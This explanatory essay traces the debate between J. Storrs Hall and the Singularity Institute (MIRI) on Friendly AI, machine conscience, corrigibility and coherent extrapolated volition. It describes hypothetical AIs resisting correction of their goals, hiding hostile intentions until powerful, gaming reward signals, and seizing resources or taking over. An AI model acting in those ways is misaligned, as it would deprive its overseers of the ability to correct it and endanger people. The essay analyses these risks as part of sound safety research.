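# J. Storrs Hall and the Singularity Institute on Friendly AI and the risks of AI

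## The two sides, and Hall's proposal of 2000 to give machines a conscience

J. Storrs Hall is an American computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher who has argued since 2000 that people can give machines a conscience, and that such machines could become more ethical than their makers. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the same year, became associated with a more worried view. (It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.) Yudkowsky came to believe that an AI far more capable than people would be disastrous unless its builders had first solved the problem of its goals. Both sides thought a good superhuman machine was possible and well worth having, but they disagreed about how much its builders need to settle in advance.

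In this literature, a superintelligence is a mind far better than the best human minds at practically every kind of thinking. One might come from a self-improving AI, a program good enough at designing programs to produce a better version of itself, which then produces a better one still. In 2000 nobody knew whether this process would keep accelerating or stall. That May the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, held a meeting called "Confronting Singularity", and the institute's list of topics, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), includes that question. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay benevolent as it improves itself, and also for the effort to work out how to make one. Value specification means defining what an AI should aim at, or how it should find that out, precisely enough to build into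 the AI. "Help people" is not precise enough, because a program has no inherent sense of what counts as help.

Hall came to the subject from computer hardware. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in computer science from Rutgers University in 1994, a research fellowship at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Palo Alto from 1998, and the presidency of the Foresight Institute in 2009 and 2010. He describes Utility Fog, a proposed material made of swarming robots, as his best-known invention. He also counts his 2000 web essay "Ethics for Machines" among the seminal works of machine ethics. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson chose *Ethics for Machines* (2011) for their Cambridge University Press collection on the subject.

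In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than human ones start to drive events. On July 27, 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, describes its original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose listed on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 was slightly different: to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The worry behind the word "Friendly" took time to grow.

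Yudkowsky later recalled, on the site Read the Sequences, that in 2000 he believed a superintelligence would know what is right better than people do, so he saw little need to worry about safety. Then he had a small doubt, because even if life turned out to be meaningless, Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would probably still prefer not to die. Yudkowsky set out to resolve this problem and, as he tells it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, ended up working full time on how to put a morality into an AI. Timelines dates his change of mind, including the realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, to the years 2000 to 2003.

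The two circles overlapped. Hall was scheduled to run a session on "Machine Rights" at Foresight's May 2000 meeting, and Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of a design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for the meeting. Atkins (2000) reported in a mailing-list post that the weekend was great for meeting people but that most participants were less well informed than he was. In the notes for his session, Hall already warned against creating "superhuman sociopaths". For a few months, Hall was arguably more cautious than Yudkowsky, because he denied that intelligence alone would make a machine good, while Yudkowsky, by his own account, still believed it would.

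### The argument of "Ethics for Machines"

Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, defines machines unusually broadly. They include any program and any body of rules that makes people act differently than they otherwise would, such as a corporation or the United States government. A clerk acts as a sensor for such a system by recognizing the facts of a case, and the law dictates what happens next. Hall even argues that the more machine-like governments of the twentieth century did less evil than those under one man's control, such as Hitler's or Stalin's. That comparison proves little about computers, since people write a democracy's rules and can vote to change them, but it serves his main point about responsibility. People have always held the designer or operator accountable for what a machine does, and that stops working once its behavior emerges from the decisions of many people and other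 machines. Hall expects that soon after computers match human intelligence, others will far exceed it. Humans will then be the lower-order creatures, so he thinks they should teach machines some responsibilities before that happens.

Hall's view of what to teach machines depends on a theory of where human morality comes from, and he takes the first part of that theory from linguistics. Children absorb grammar without studying its rules, because the human brain has structures that make some kinds of grammar easy to learn and others impossible. Building on Adam Smith and the other "moral sense" philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment, Hall contends that people pick up moral codes the same way, and that the codes differ between cultures within limits the brain sets. Where children have no adequate code to learn, he thinks their moral faculty can generate a serviceable new one, much as the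 children of people who share only a makeshift pidgin turn it into a full language.

The theory's second part is evolutionary. Many dealings between people have the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Before modern science, people also didn't understand many of the effects of their actions. A rule that goes against common sense, or against the interest of the person obeying it, can therefore greatly benefit a group if most members follow it, even if nobody understands why. Hall allows that the rules may arise at random, as long as groups with useful ones grow, conquer or attract imitators. He adds that a rule must feel absolute to the person who holds it, since otherwise self-interest would weaken it within a few generations. The theory therefore predicts that people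 will feel that right and wrong run deeper than any such evolutionary explanation.

Hall concludes from this that moral codes can be "smarter" than the people who follow them, which is the claim that matters most for machines. He imagines a culture that throws out its inherited rules and tells everyone to do whatever best advances the prosperity and security of the whole. He thinks it would do badly because people are mentally equipped to obey rules but not to make that calculation, and because the old rules handled long-term effects that nobody had worked out. People who revise their own morality also tend to start by bending it toward their own interests. Hall blames confidence in such revisions for some social catastrophes, including certain experiments with socialism. If he is right, a programmer who writes down what morality seems to be for will leave out part of what makes it work.

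Hall admits that moral codes include some rules that neither helped nor hurt and were passed down with the rest. He answers the worry that the world has changed too much for old codes by saying that much of their wisdom concerns the mathematics of dealings between self-interested agents, which is the same now as under the Pharaohs. This reply is fair for people but weaker for machines. A program that can copy itself, or inspect another program's code before making a bargain, deals with others under different conditions, and no moral tradition has had generations to adapt to them. Hall allows that computer simulation might one day help in judging rules, if the models account for how people and machines actually adopt and follow them.

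Hall rejects the idea of ordering machines to protect people, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He argues that instructions that treat humans as a special case will not survive in a mind smarter than their authors, which will find a loophole, reinterpret the words or reprogram itself. In his session notes, he compares this to corporations hiring the best minds available to get around the tax laws. But a corporation looks for loopholes because taxes reduce its profit. A machine would need some aim of its own that the order frustrates, and Hall does not say where that aim would come from. His argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that an order is a poor safeguard when it is added to a mind that already wants something else. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) also refused to rely on forcibly constraining an AI.

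Hall wants to give machines a universal ethics instead of orders, one as valuable to them as to people. He considers a rule that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge attributed to the statistician I. J. Good, to treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. The rule suits a world with several levels of mind, but Hall thinks it relies on deriving ethics from first principles, and he distrusts the principles. He points out that a law requiring everybody to serve redheaded white men first could still be called universal. He argues that machines would keep a conscience for a practical reason, because creatures that are intelligent, largely independent and not omniscient need morality to live together. A machine as smart as a person should be able to see this, especially since it will probably want to build smarter machines of its own.

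Hall then goes further than most writers on the subject and argues that people have a duty to build such machines. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what society people would choose if they did not know which place in it they would occupy. In Hall's version, one option is the human world plus some "robotic demigods", wise and sensitive and superior to people in every way. The chooser might turn out to be a demigod, and even the humans would benefit from having them around. The only drawback Hall can find is envy. He concludes that if people can create their moral superiors, they must, because their superiors would take better care of anything people now value. But the thought experiment assumes that the demigods are good, so while it gives a reason to want them, it doesn't show how to build them.

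Hall believed that machine societies would eventually evolve consciences unaided, as human societies had. But he expected the process to be very long and wasteful, with most societies of AIs dying off because their crude early ethics left them fighting one another, and a few finally stumbling on something sound. "Personally I don't want to wait," he wrote, and he called it "blatantly stupid" to build superhuman machines with no conscience in the meantime. He asked for research that would explain the human moral sense in enough technical detail for engineers to build something like it. He acknowledged that this would take time, since programmers had been struggling with language for fifty years and hardly anyone had begun on ethics. He wanted engineers to copy the human ability to learn a morality and to give it an ethic to learn, but he did not ask anyone to write out a complete list of values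 first.

### Peter Voss's objections

Peter Voss, who like Hall was a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, answered with an essay, "Ethics for Transhumans", which he summarized in the institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*. Voss argues that Hall's definitions are vague and shifting, that his talk of "duty" is confused, and that he mixes up description with prescription. He complains that Hall assumes "group dynamism" is the goal of morality without defining or defending it. He also thinks Hall gets the ethical instinct wrong, condemns self-interest and common sense, dismisses the possibility of deriving morality by reason, and overlooks how much morality depends on high intelligence and consciousness.

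Some of Voss's criticism is mistaken. Hall does define his main terms. A code is what the moral instinct learns, and a rule is the part of a code that covers a particular kind of situation. Hall supports his doubts about deriving morality from reason with an argument about the choice of axioms, so Voss can disagree but can hardly call this an oversight. Hall doesn't quite condemn self-interest either. He says that codes work against *perceived* self-interest, and his hopes for machines depend on their seeing that a conscience is good for them too. He also says explicitly that until people understand consciousness far better, they should treat whatever acts conscious as if it were.

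The charge about description and prescription is much harder to answer. Hall's theory describes how societies came by their codes, and he moves from there to what is right without defending the step. He writes that it is "probably a moral thing" for corporations to exist, because Western societies with corporations have been more dynamic than others. He never explains why anyone should want a society to be dynamic, in a sense that includes numbers and military power. He cites slavery as a common practice under viable codes, and a slaveholding society that outgrew and conquered its neighbors would pass his test. His use of "duty" has the same problem. In most of the essay a duty is something a person's inherited code imposes, but no inherited code imposes a duty to build superhuman machines.

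This is a serious gap for people who may have to live beside such machines. A society of AIs could be peaceful and vigorous, with an excellent moral code among its members, and still have no place for humans. Hall's one counterargument is that moral codes tend to become more inclusive, because groups that merge their moralities gain in trade and security. But he says this happens only where competition for resources is not too great, and humans might have little to offer machines that do everything better.

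The essay's last page may offer a solution. There Hall leaves dynamism aside and appeals to things his readers already care about: educated children, the arts and sciences, the biosphere, and liberty. He says moral superiors would value these even more than people do. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of what societies are for, but it works only if the machines are superior by a standard that includes those things. Their builders would have to ensure that somehow, which is again the problem of value specification.

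Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who chaired the Foresight Institute, had commented on a draft of Hall's paper. The Foresight Institute published his strong recommendation in a notice on its website, *"Ethics for Machines" paper*, and asked readers whether Hall should expand the work into a book, as he later did in *Beyond AI* (2007). Drexler praised the Singularity Institute's treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, just as warmly the following year. In a blurb at the front, he credited the Singularity Institute with starting to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. Such praise does not test an argument, and he may mostly have been glad that anyone was working on the question, but he evidently saw no need to choose between the two.

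## Why the Singularity Institute wanted an AI's goals settled first

Before anyone built a self-improving AI, the Singularity Institute wanted to know how the machine would find out what to aim at and how it would keep that aim while rewriting its own code. It didn't ask for a finished list of values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) ranked the parts of the job by difficulty. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, that choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and that the hardest part was designing a framework for the goal that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. For instance, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

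### A machine that expects its goals to be wrong

*Creating Friendly AI* discusses at length the problem of correcting an AI's goals. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. If the AI refuses, its future self will pursue all three, and if it agrees, only two. Refusing better serves the goals it has now, so it will resist. Yudkowsky noticed that the same AI would not defend a mere means to an end in this way. It would drop a plan if it learned that the plan no longer served its purpose.

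Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold its ultimate goals just as loosely. It would aim at Friendliness as something outside its own mind, and treat its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis that might be wrong. He contrasted this with two simpler designs. An AI told to satisfy whatever is stored in its memory under "Friendliness" could replace the contents with something easier to satisfy. An AI told to satisfy one particular description would not make that substitution, but it would resist any attempt to improve the description.

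The AI then treats what the programmers say as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve a Friendly action 80% of the time and an unFriendly one 1% of the time. If they approve, the probability that the action is Friendly rises to (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01), or 99.86%. If they object, the probability that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. If they say nothing, the probability that it is Friendly rises to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one.

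An AI that is unsure whether its description of Friendliness is right has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky gives the plan an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description affects most plans equally, so it rarely changes a decision. But it counts against any plan that would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI could then no longer find out from them what the description gets wrong.

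Yudkowsky illustrated the need for caution with imaginary conversations. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. One version of the AI accepts his correction but has already transformed the Midwest. A better version remembers that it has been wrong about goals before and judges that a ten-second delay would do far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks before acting.

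The AI also had to correct errors that nobody had pointed out to it. Yudkowsky compared these to a stray "q" typed in the middle of "friendly", which the typist deletes because it was never part of the plan. The AI would see its code as the result of the programmers' intentions, carried out through their design and then their keystrokes. It could then treat a bug, or even a misconceived design, like the stray letter. If it ever decided that humans were fundamentally wrong about its purpose, that conclusion would discredit its own goals too, since they came from humans, and it would have no better source of goals.

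This approach has some obvious weak points. The AI trusts its programmers because they typed in that they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but thought the problem was not fatal. He also warned that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough, because if certain signals raise or lower those probabilities, the AI may end up pursuing the signals. Because an AI that had gone wrong would probably pretend to be Friendly until it was powerful, he proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input to the machine. Investigators could then reconstruct any past state and search for the moment when the AI decided to hide its intentions. He doubted that the Institute could afford one at first.

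Yudkowsky soon lost faith in much of this. In a June 2006 email exchange with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the treatise that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. The treatise is therefore more reliable as a record of what the Institute wanted than as a guide to building it.

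### Coherent extrapolated volition

The 2004 paper gave a new answer to the question of what the AI should look for. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew more, which in this case is box B.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity, and to much more than simple facts. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which Fred believes is never a good reason to kill. Since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified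 by the plan, Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the predicted wishes to block something more easily than they could bring it about, since long-range predictions of what people would want are unreliable. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

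The programmers would not have to get all this exactly right, because the procedure would first work out what should replace it, which might be a better procedure, a constitution or no AI at all. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky explained that the collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something external for an independent AI to satisfy. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likewise describes the proposal as a system for discovering goals, used instead of programming in a particular moral theory.

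Yudkowsky had two main objections to giving an AI a written list of principles. People have hundreds of drives, so an AI with ten commandments would ignore everything the commandments left out. The people writing the principles might also be wrong. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) points out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper also suggests that an AI could learn human values by watching people, asking questions or scanning brains.

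The Institute wanted an AI that prefers to be Friendly, not one restrained against its own preferences by what the same paper calls "an extra conscience module." This does not seem to be a reply to Hall, since the paper cites *Beyond AI* only in a list of work on modeling AI risks, and Hall did not want to restrain a hostile mind either. An AI that prefers to be Friendly would stay that way, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. But an AI with slightly wrong values would resist having them fixed, for the same reason. Unless the AI also values being corrected, this stability makes it even more important to get its values right at the start.

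Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proposal was unfinished, that some of its problems might be impossible or ill-defined, and that he might scrap it in 2005. He was also unsure whether a "Last Judge" should approve or veto the predicted outcome before the AI went ahead. An American from 1800 shown the year 2000 might well have vetoed it, even though some of the changes that horrified him would have been moral progress.

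### The argument for doing this first

The Institute's case rests on three premises. Intelligence doesn't by itself give a machine human values. Only a small share of possible goals would lead to a future people could accept. And people may not get a second attempt, because an AI could become too powerful to correct before anyone noticed the mistake. The conclusion needs all three. For example, if people could reliably fix a bad AI, the scarcity of acceptable goals would only mean that they needed several tries.

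Yudkowsky (2006) argued that we can't tell what a mind will do from what it could do without asking what it wants. He made this argument in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008. The *Giant cheesecake fallacy* is to ignore what the mind wants and reason, for example, that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* applies the idea both to people who assume that a powerful AI would cure diseases and to people who assume that it would exterminate humanity.

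So the Institute needed another reason to expect harm. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* argues that a superintelligence would tend to take resources useful for its goals, whatever those were, including the energy and matter that people need to live. That makes an AI's indifference to people dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely such indifference is.

The Institute used the point about intelligence against Hall himself in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) quote his remark that criminality in humans is strongly and negatively correlated with IQ, which he had offered as partial evidence that machines may be more moral than people. They reply that a machine's ability to achieve goals has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain the correlation. Their objection to this evidence is right, but Hall had other grounds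 for his optimism.

Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile*, posted on January 29, 2009, that only a small range of goals would lead to a future people would value. His example is an AI that has every human value except a dislike of repetition. It looks for the best possible experience until further searching no longer seems worthwhile. Then it takes apart the stars and builds civilizations of minds that live through that one experience over and over. A person might be delighted to have the experience once. The AI has almost all the right values, yet most of what people would have valued about the future is gone. Yudkowsky has compared this to dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted.

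The example shows that one omission can ruin everything, but not that most omissions would, and Yudkowsky granted that some losses would be survivable. It also assumes that a single goal system shapes the whole future. If many machines with different goals had to compete or bargain, none of them could fill the universe with its favorite moment, though people might not like the result either. Some human values are also more likely than others to turn up in other minds. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain and a medium chance of having something like human boredom. He rated the chance of boredom as low for an AI that grew out of self-improving code.

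Muehlhauser and Helm approach the question of an AI's goals through moral philosophy. They imagine a "Golem Genie" with unlimited power that will enforce whatever moral theory it is given, literally and until the end of time. If it maximizes pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of bliss. If it minimizes human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. People's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so a genie told to maximize the satisfaction of desires might find it easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

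Muehlhauser and Helm think rules work no better. Like Hall, they expect a superintelligence to get around any rule that is not part of its goals. A rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs definitions of "harm" and "humans", and defining harm by pain leads back to the earlier problems. They concede that they can't show that every moral theory would fail. They recommend extrapolating people's values instead, but admit that nobody knows which method to use, whose values to include or how far those values would converge. Their argument is good evidence against giving unlimited power to a simple formula, but weaker evidence against a system that learns from a great many human judgments, which is roughly what Hibbard had proposed.

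### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, complained that the Institute neglected politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and had relied on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers. Hibbard answered that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He argued that the corporations and governments that owned these AIs would choose their values, and that only public pressure and regulation could make them serve everyone. He also said the Institute left crucial words like "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy organization could interpret them as it liked.

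Hibbard (2005) also criticized the next proposal in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He doubted that people's predicted wishes would converge, and asked what would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence without using the method. He preferred an AI that values long-term human happiness and keeps learning about it by interacting with people.

In his 2006 reply, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could learn the wrong distinction from its training. He used an often-repeated story, of uncertain origin, about an army program that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. Both distinctions fitted the training photographs. In the same way, an AI trained on pictures of smiling people might later count tiny smiley faces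 as happiness. It could easily tell smiley faces from people, but the pictures would not show which distinction its trainers cared about.

Hibbard called this scenario inconsistent because it needs a machine clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human. He said people largely agree about what counts as a human, and an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do so. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would remain, because tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might meet the AI's goal just as well.

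Hibbard was right that capable machines would learn such distinctions, and today's models can explain why a drawing of a smile is not a happy person. But understanding what people mean doesn't make a machine pursue it, so Yudkowsky's worry about the reward still holds. On politics, Hibbard was clearly ahead of Yudkowsky, who had treated it as a distraction in his 2004 paper and in his 2008 chapter judged it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change.

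### From Friendly AI to a call to stop

By 2013 researchers outside the Institute were questioning whether safety had to come first in the design. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that a project would need to work with safety in mind from the start, because you probably can't add Friendly AI to a big existing system. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thinks this is more a matter of degree, and that more technical work would let people add safety later. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubts that an AI would be dangerous merely because it used perceptual systems that nobody fully understood.

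Yudkowsky partly agreed. He was happy to put a statistical vision system inside a Friendly AI, but he was nervous about learned policies that controlled how the AI modified itself. He also distrusted testing, since a superintelligence would face conditions that no test had covered.

Yudkowsky later gave up hope of getting extrapolated volition right the first time. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that human values were far too complex for anyone to build them, or a procedure for finding them, into the first powerful AI. He thought building an AI that accepts correction was somewhat less hopeless, but he expected that to fail too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This follows from the old premises if you don't expect anyone to solve the problem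 in time. It also depends on the kind of political action Hibbard had accused the Institute of neglecting. Yudkowsky did not think a pause of a few years would be enough, and in a 2023 interview he said he hoped people could use the time to make humans smarter.

Ethics Unwrapped, an educational program at the University of Texas, finds the book's parables and science fiction entertaining and generally plausible on their face. But it calls the authors' case "deeply" handicapped, because superintelligence may never arrive, or may work in ways nobody can foresee. This is a fair criticism of their confidence, but it gives little reason to feel safe, since a machine nobody can foresee is also hard to prepare for.

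Amodei's company, Anthropic, tries to shape its large models' values as it trains them. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) presents a document used to train the company's general-access Claude models. Most of the document explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first and ethics second. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic says it chose this order because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

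Yudkowsky similarly reasoned in 2001 that the builders would probably make mistakes, so the AI should let them make corrections. But he wanted the AI to accept correction because of how its goals worked. Anthropic explains to a model why it should accept correction and trains it to agree. Whether a far more capable model would still agree depends on how well the training carries over to situations it never covered, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 2013.

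## Why Hall expected ethical machines without a finished specification

Hall shared much of the Institute's worry about the first superhuman machines. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, chapter 20 of his book *Beyond AI* (2007), he names the Singularity Institute as a think tank that makes self-improving AI a top concern. The fear is that such an AI might remove whatever conscience its builders gave it, or leave it out of a successor. Hall replies that the builders first choose whether to give their machines a conscience. He calls an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath" and thought somebody would almost certainly build one, probably within two decades.

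Hall had practical reasons to expect that machines would be built without a finished ethical specification. Armed forces and corporations sponsored much of the most advanced research. An army does not want a machine that questions orders on moral grounds, and a company wants profit. Most other AI researchers ignored morality altogether. Hall excused them because making a machine intelligent was hard enough, and there would be time to work on safeguards once that was done. Yudkowsky thought almost the opposite, that a project had to consider safety from the start.

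Hall also argued that any goal creates rivalry. If two agents can use the same resource and their goals are not identical, each will do better by using it than by leaving it to the other. This can happen even if people programmed both agents to seek the good of humanity, because their specific goals may still differ wildly. The Institute used similar reasoning to explain why an AI that is merely indifferent to people would be dangerous.

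His most serious warning is that AIs might be far more unequal in ability than people are, and that one with an early lead could use it to gather resources. The strong would then have little reason to help the weak, who could do nothing for them in return. Peter (2007), of the Bayesian Investor Blog, complains in a review also titled *Beyond AI* that Hall notices this danger and then dismisses it. Hall calls the idea of a single AI taking over the world by its own efforts "ludicrous", partly because he expected AI to improve gradually. Peter agrees that some takeover stories are too fast to be plausible, but points out that if AIs improve at different rates for long enough, the gap could still make most of Hall's discussion of ethics irrelevant.

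Hall is less reliable on Yudkowsky's views. He lists Yudkowsky among commentators who suggest that AIs would lack people's baser instincts and so would not need moral restraints. Yudkowsky did argue in *Creating Friendly AI* that selfishness evolved in humans, and that an AI would not develop it in the human way unless somebody built it in. But he did not conclude that such an AI would be safe, since the treatise would then have been unnecessary.

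### Advantages a machine could have over people

Hall's hopes for ethical machines begin with a comparison between AIs and children. He says human babies are born to lie, cheat and steal, because their genes cannot be tailored in advance to the society they will grow up in and so equip them for the worst. Children grow out of this if that society is civilized. Hall thinks an AI could instead be built to start out nice and learn selfishness and revenge only if it has to.

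An AI could also inherit experience directly. Hall thinks of morality as a summary of lessons that earlier generations learned from hard experience, and people receive only the summary. AIs can copy programs and perhaps memories, so a new one might remember what happened to many others before it existed. It would then have less need for rules that override its common sense. In 2000, Hall had considered such rules essential for people.

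Builders could leave out some human traits as well. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, ordinary people were willing to torture a stranger because a scientist told them to. Hall blames an inherited respect for rank, which he thinks markets and science have made unnecessary. He would also leave out anger, since a police force deters crime better than the desire for revenge does. But he doesn't mention that a machine that never lets an authority override its conscience will resist its builders when its conscience is wrong. Yudkowsky's 2001 design was largely about letting builders correct such mistakes.

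Because an AI need not die of old age, it has reason to care about the distant future and to fear being found out. In a lecture in December 2006, Hall compared short-sighted cheating to a mistake made by early chess programs, which would take a pawn with the queen and then lose the queen on the next move because they hadn't searched that far. He thought the more intelligent minds an AI had around it, the more likely they were to discover its cheating, so taking a long view would tend to make it honest.

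Hall took another argument from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Programs that did well had more copies in the next generation, and cooperative ones came to dominate. Hall noticed that the program that emerges from a population is often only slightly nicer than the average. Much nicer programs do badly if they arrive too early, because programs that cheat exploit them. He called this pattern the "moral ladder". An AI that understood the ladder could skip the trial and error, behave a little better than its neighbors and join others doing the same. It could show that it was trustworthy by publishing the source code of its utility function, the part of the program that rates outcomes as good or bad.

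These mechanisms would probably help in a society of roughly equal machines, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't include the option of seizing an opponent's computer. The moral ladder only requires an AI to be slightly nicer than its surroundings, which may not be very nice if the surroundings are the selfish corporate AIs that Hall predicted. Today's large models also have no separate utility function to publish. Any values they have are spread across billions of learned numbers, which researchers can only partly interpret.

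### Traits that survive rewriting

A machine that starts out good could lose its good qualities as it improves itself. Hall explained this problem in the 2006 lecture with a simple model of a mind. One part, the world model, predicts the results of each possible action, and another part, the utility function, picks the best. The AI can improve its world model by comparing predictions with what happens. It has no similar way to improve its utility function, because that function is its only standard for judging good and bad.

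Hall considered it a problem that a machine would tend to keep its original goals, because he wanted machines to grow morally. He described a small child's morality as "mine, mine, mine", which adults are glad to have outgrown. A machine that understood the world far better than its makers might find that its original ideas of good and bad no longer applied. The Institute was partly reassured by the same tendency, since good goals would last, though Yudkowsky's 2001 design also allowed for goals to improve.

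Hall wanted builders to look for good traits that a mind would keep however much it rewrote itself, and to start with those. He called these traits invariants, after the mathematical term for a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes. His candidates included love of knowledge, an understanding of economics and game theory, long planning horizons and the ability to prove oneself trustworthy. An AI that understands game theory is unlikely to think that forgetting it would be an improvement. He also included self-interest, although he had listed it among the dangers, because a community can reward or punish a creature that cares what happens to itself. He said the list was only a beginning and that the important thing was to search for invariants.

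A mind keeps these traits because they are useful, but most of them are useful for bad purposes too. Hall says that love of knowledge will help a machine with any goal, which is a good reason to expect the trait to last, but the goal could be to get rid of people. Trustworthiness is closer to ethics, but it helps a machine only when dealing with someone whose trust is worth having. The Institute instead wanted an AI to care about people for their own sake, so that it would go on treating them well when they had nothing to offer it.

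If the right goals are as hard to specify as the Institute believed, Hall's approach has one advantage, because it relies on traits that machines would keep even without a full specification. Some of these traits might make a society of machines more peaceful. Hall also wanted builders to give AIs an ethic to start with. But concern for humans is not among his invariants, so he needs another reason to think AIs would keep it.

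### New laws for robots

In September 2007 Hall spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which the Singularity Institute organized. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reports that Hall argued against fixed moral rules by asking how the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi would apply to the Enron scandal. Bailey found that the Code did deal with commercial fraud, since a herdsman who lied about the growth of a flock had to repay ten times the loss. But applying that rule to Enron requires recognizing that a false count of sheep and a false set of accounts are the same kind of offense. Hall wanted machines to have a conscience that could extend old rules to new cases in this way.

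Yudkowsky made a similar point at the Summit. He asked the audience to imagine what values the ancient Greeks would have put into their AIs. Those AIs would surely have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery. So neither man wanted to fix the morality of 2007 in a machine forever, but they disagreed about how it should change. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition, while Hall expected the machine's own conscience to mature.

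*Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (Singularity News, 2007) lists the new laws Hall proposed in the talk. A robot must understand as much as possible, including how ideas evolve. It must be open source, so that others can inspect its motives. It must be "economically sentient", meaning that it understands economics and acts accordingly. The fourth law is the Boy Scout Law, which requires a robot to be trustworthy, loyal, helpful, friendly and so on, and to do a good turn daily.

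The first three laws closely resemble Hall's invariants. The fourth is the only one that directly requires kindness to others, and Hall left it to the machine to learn what kindness is. The fourth law also requires obedience, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to build machines that authority cannot compel to act against their conscience.

Hall predicted in the same talk that by 2050 management software would run most corporations, with "make a profit" as its first law. He took some comfort from the economist Robin Hanson's remark to him that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and are not all dead. Hall gave some of the credit to outside audits. This is a fair point, but a corporation also depends on human employees, who can refuse an order or report a crime. A company run entirely by software would lack that safeguard.

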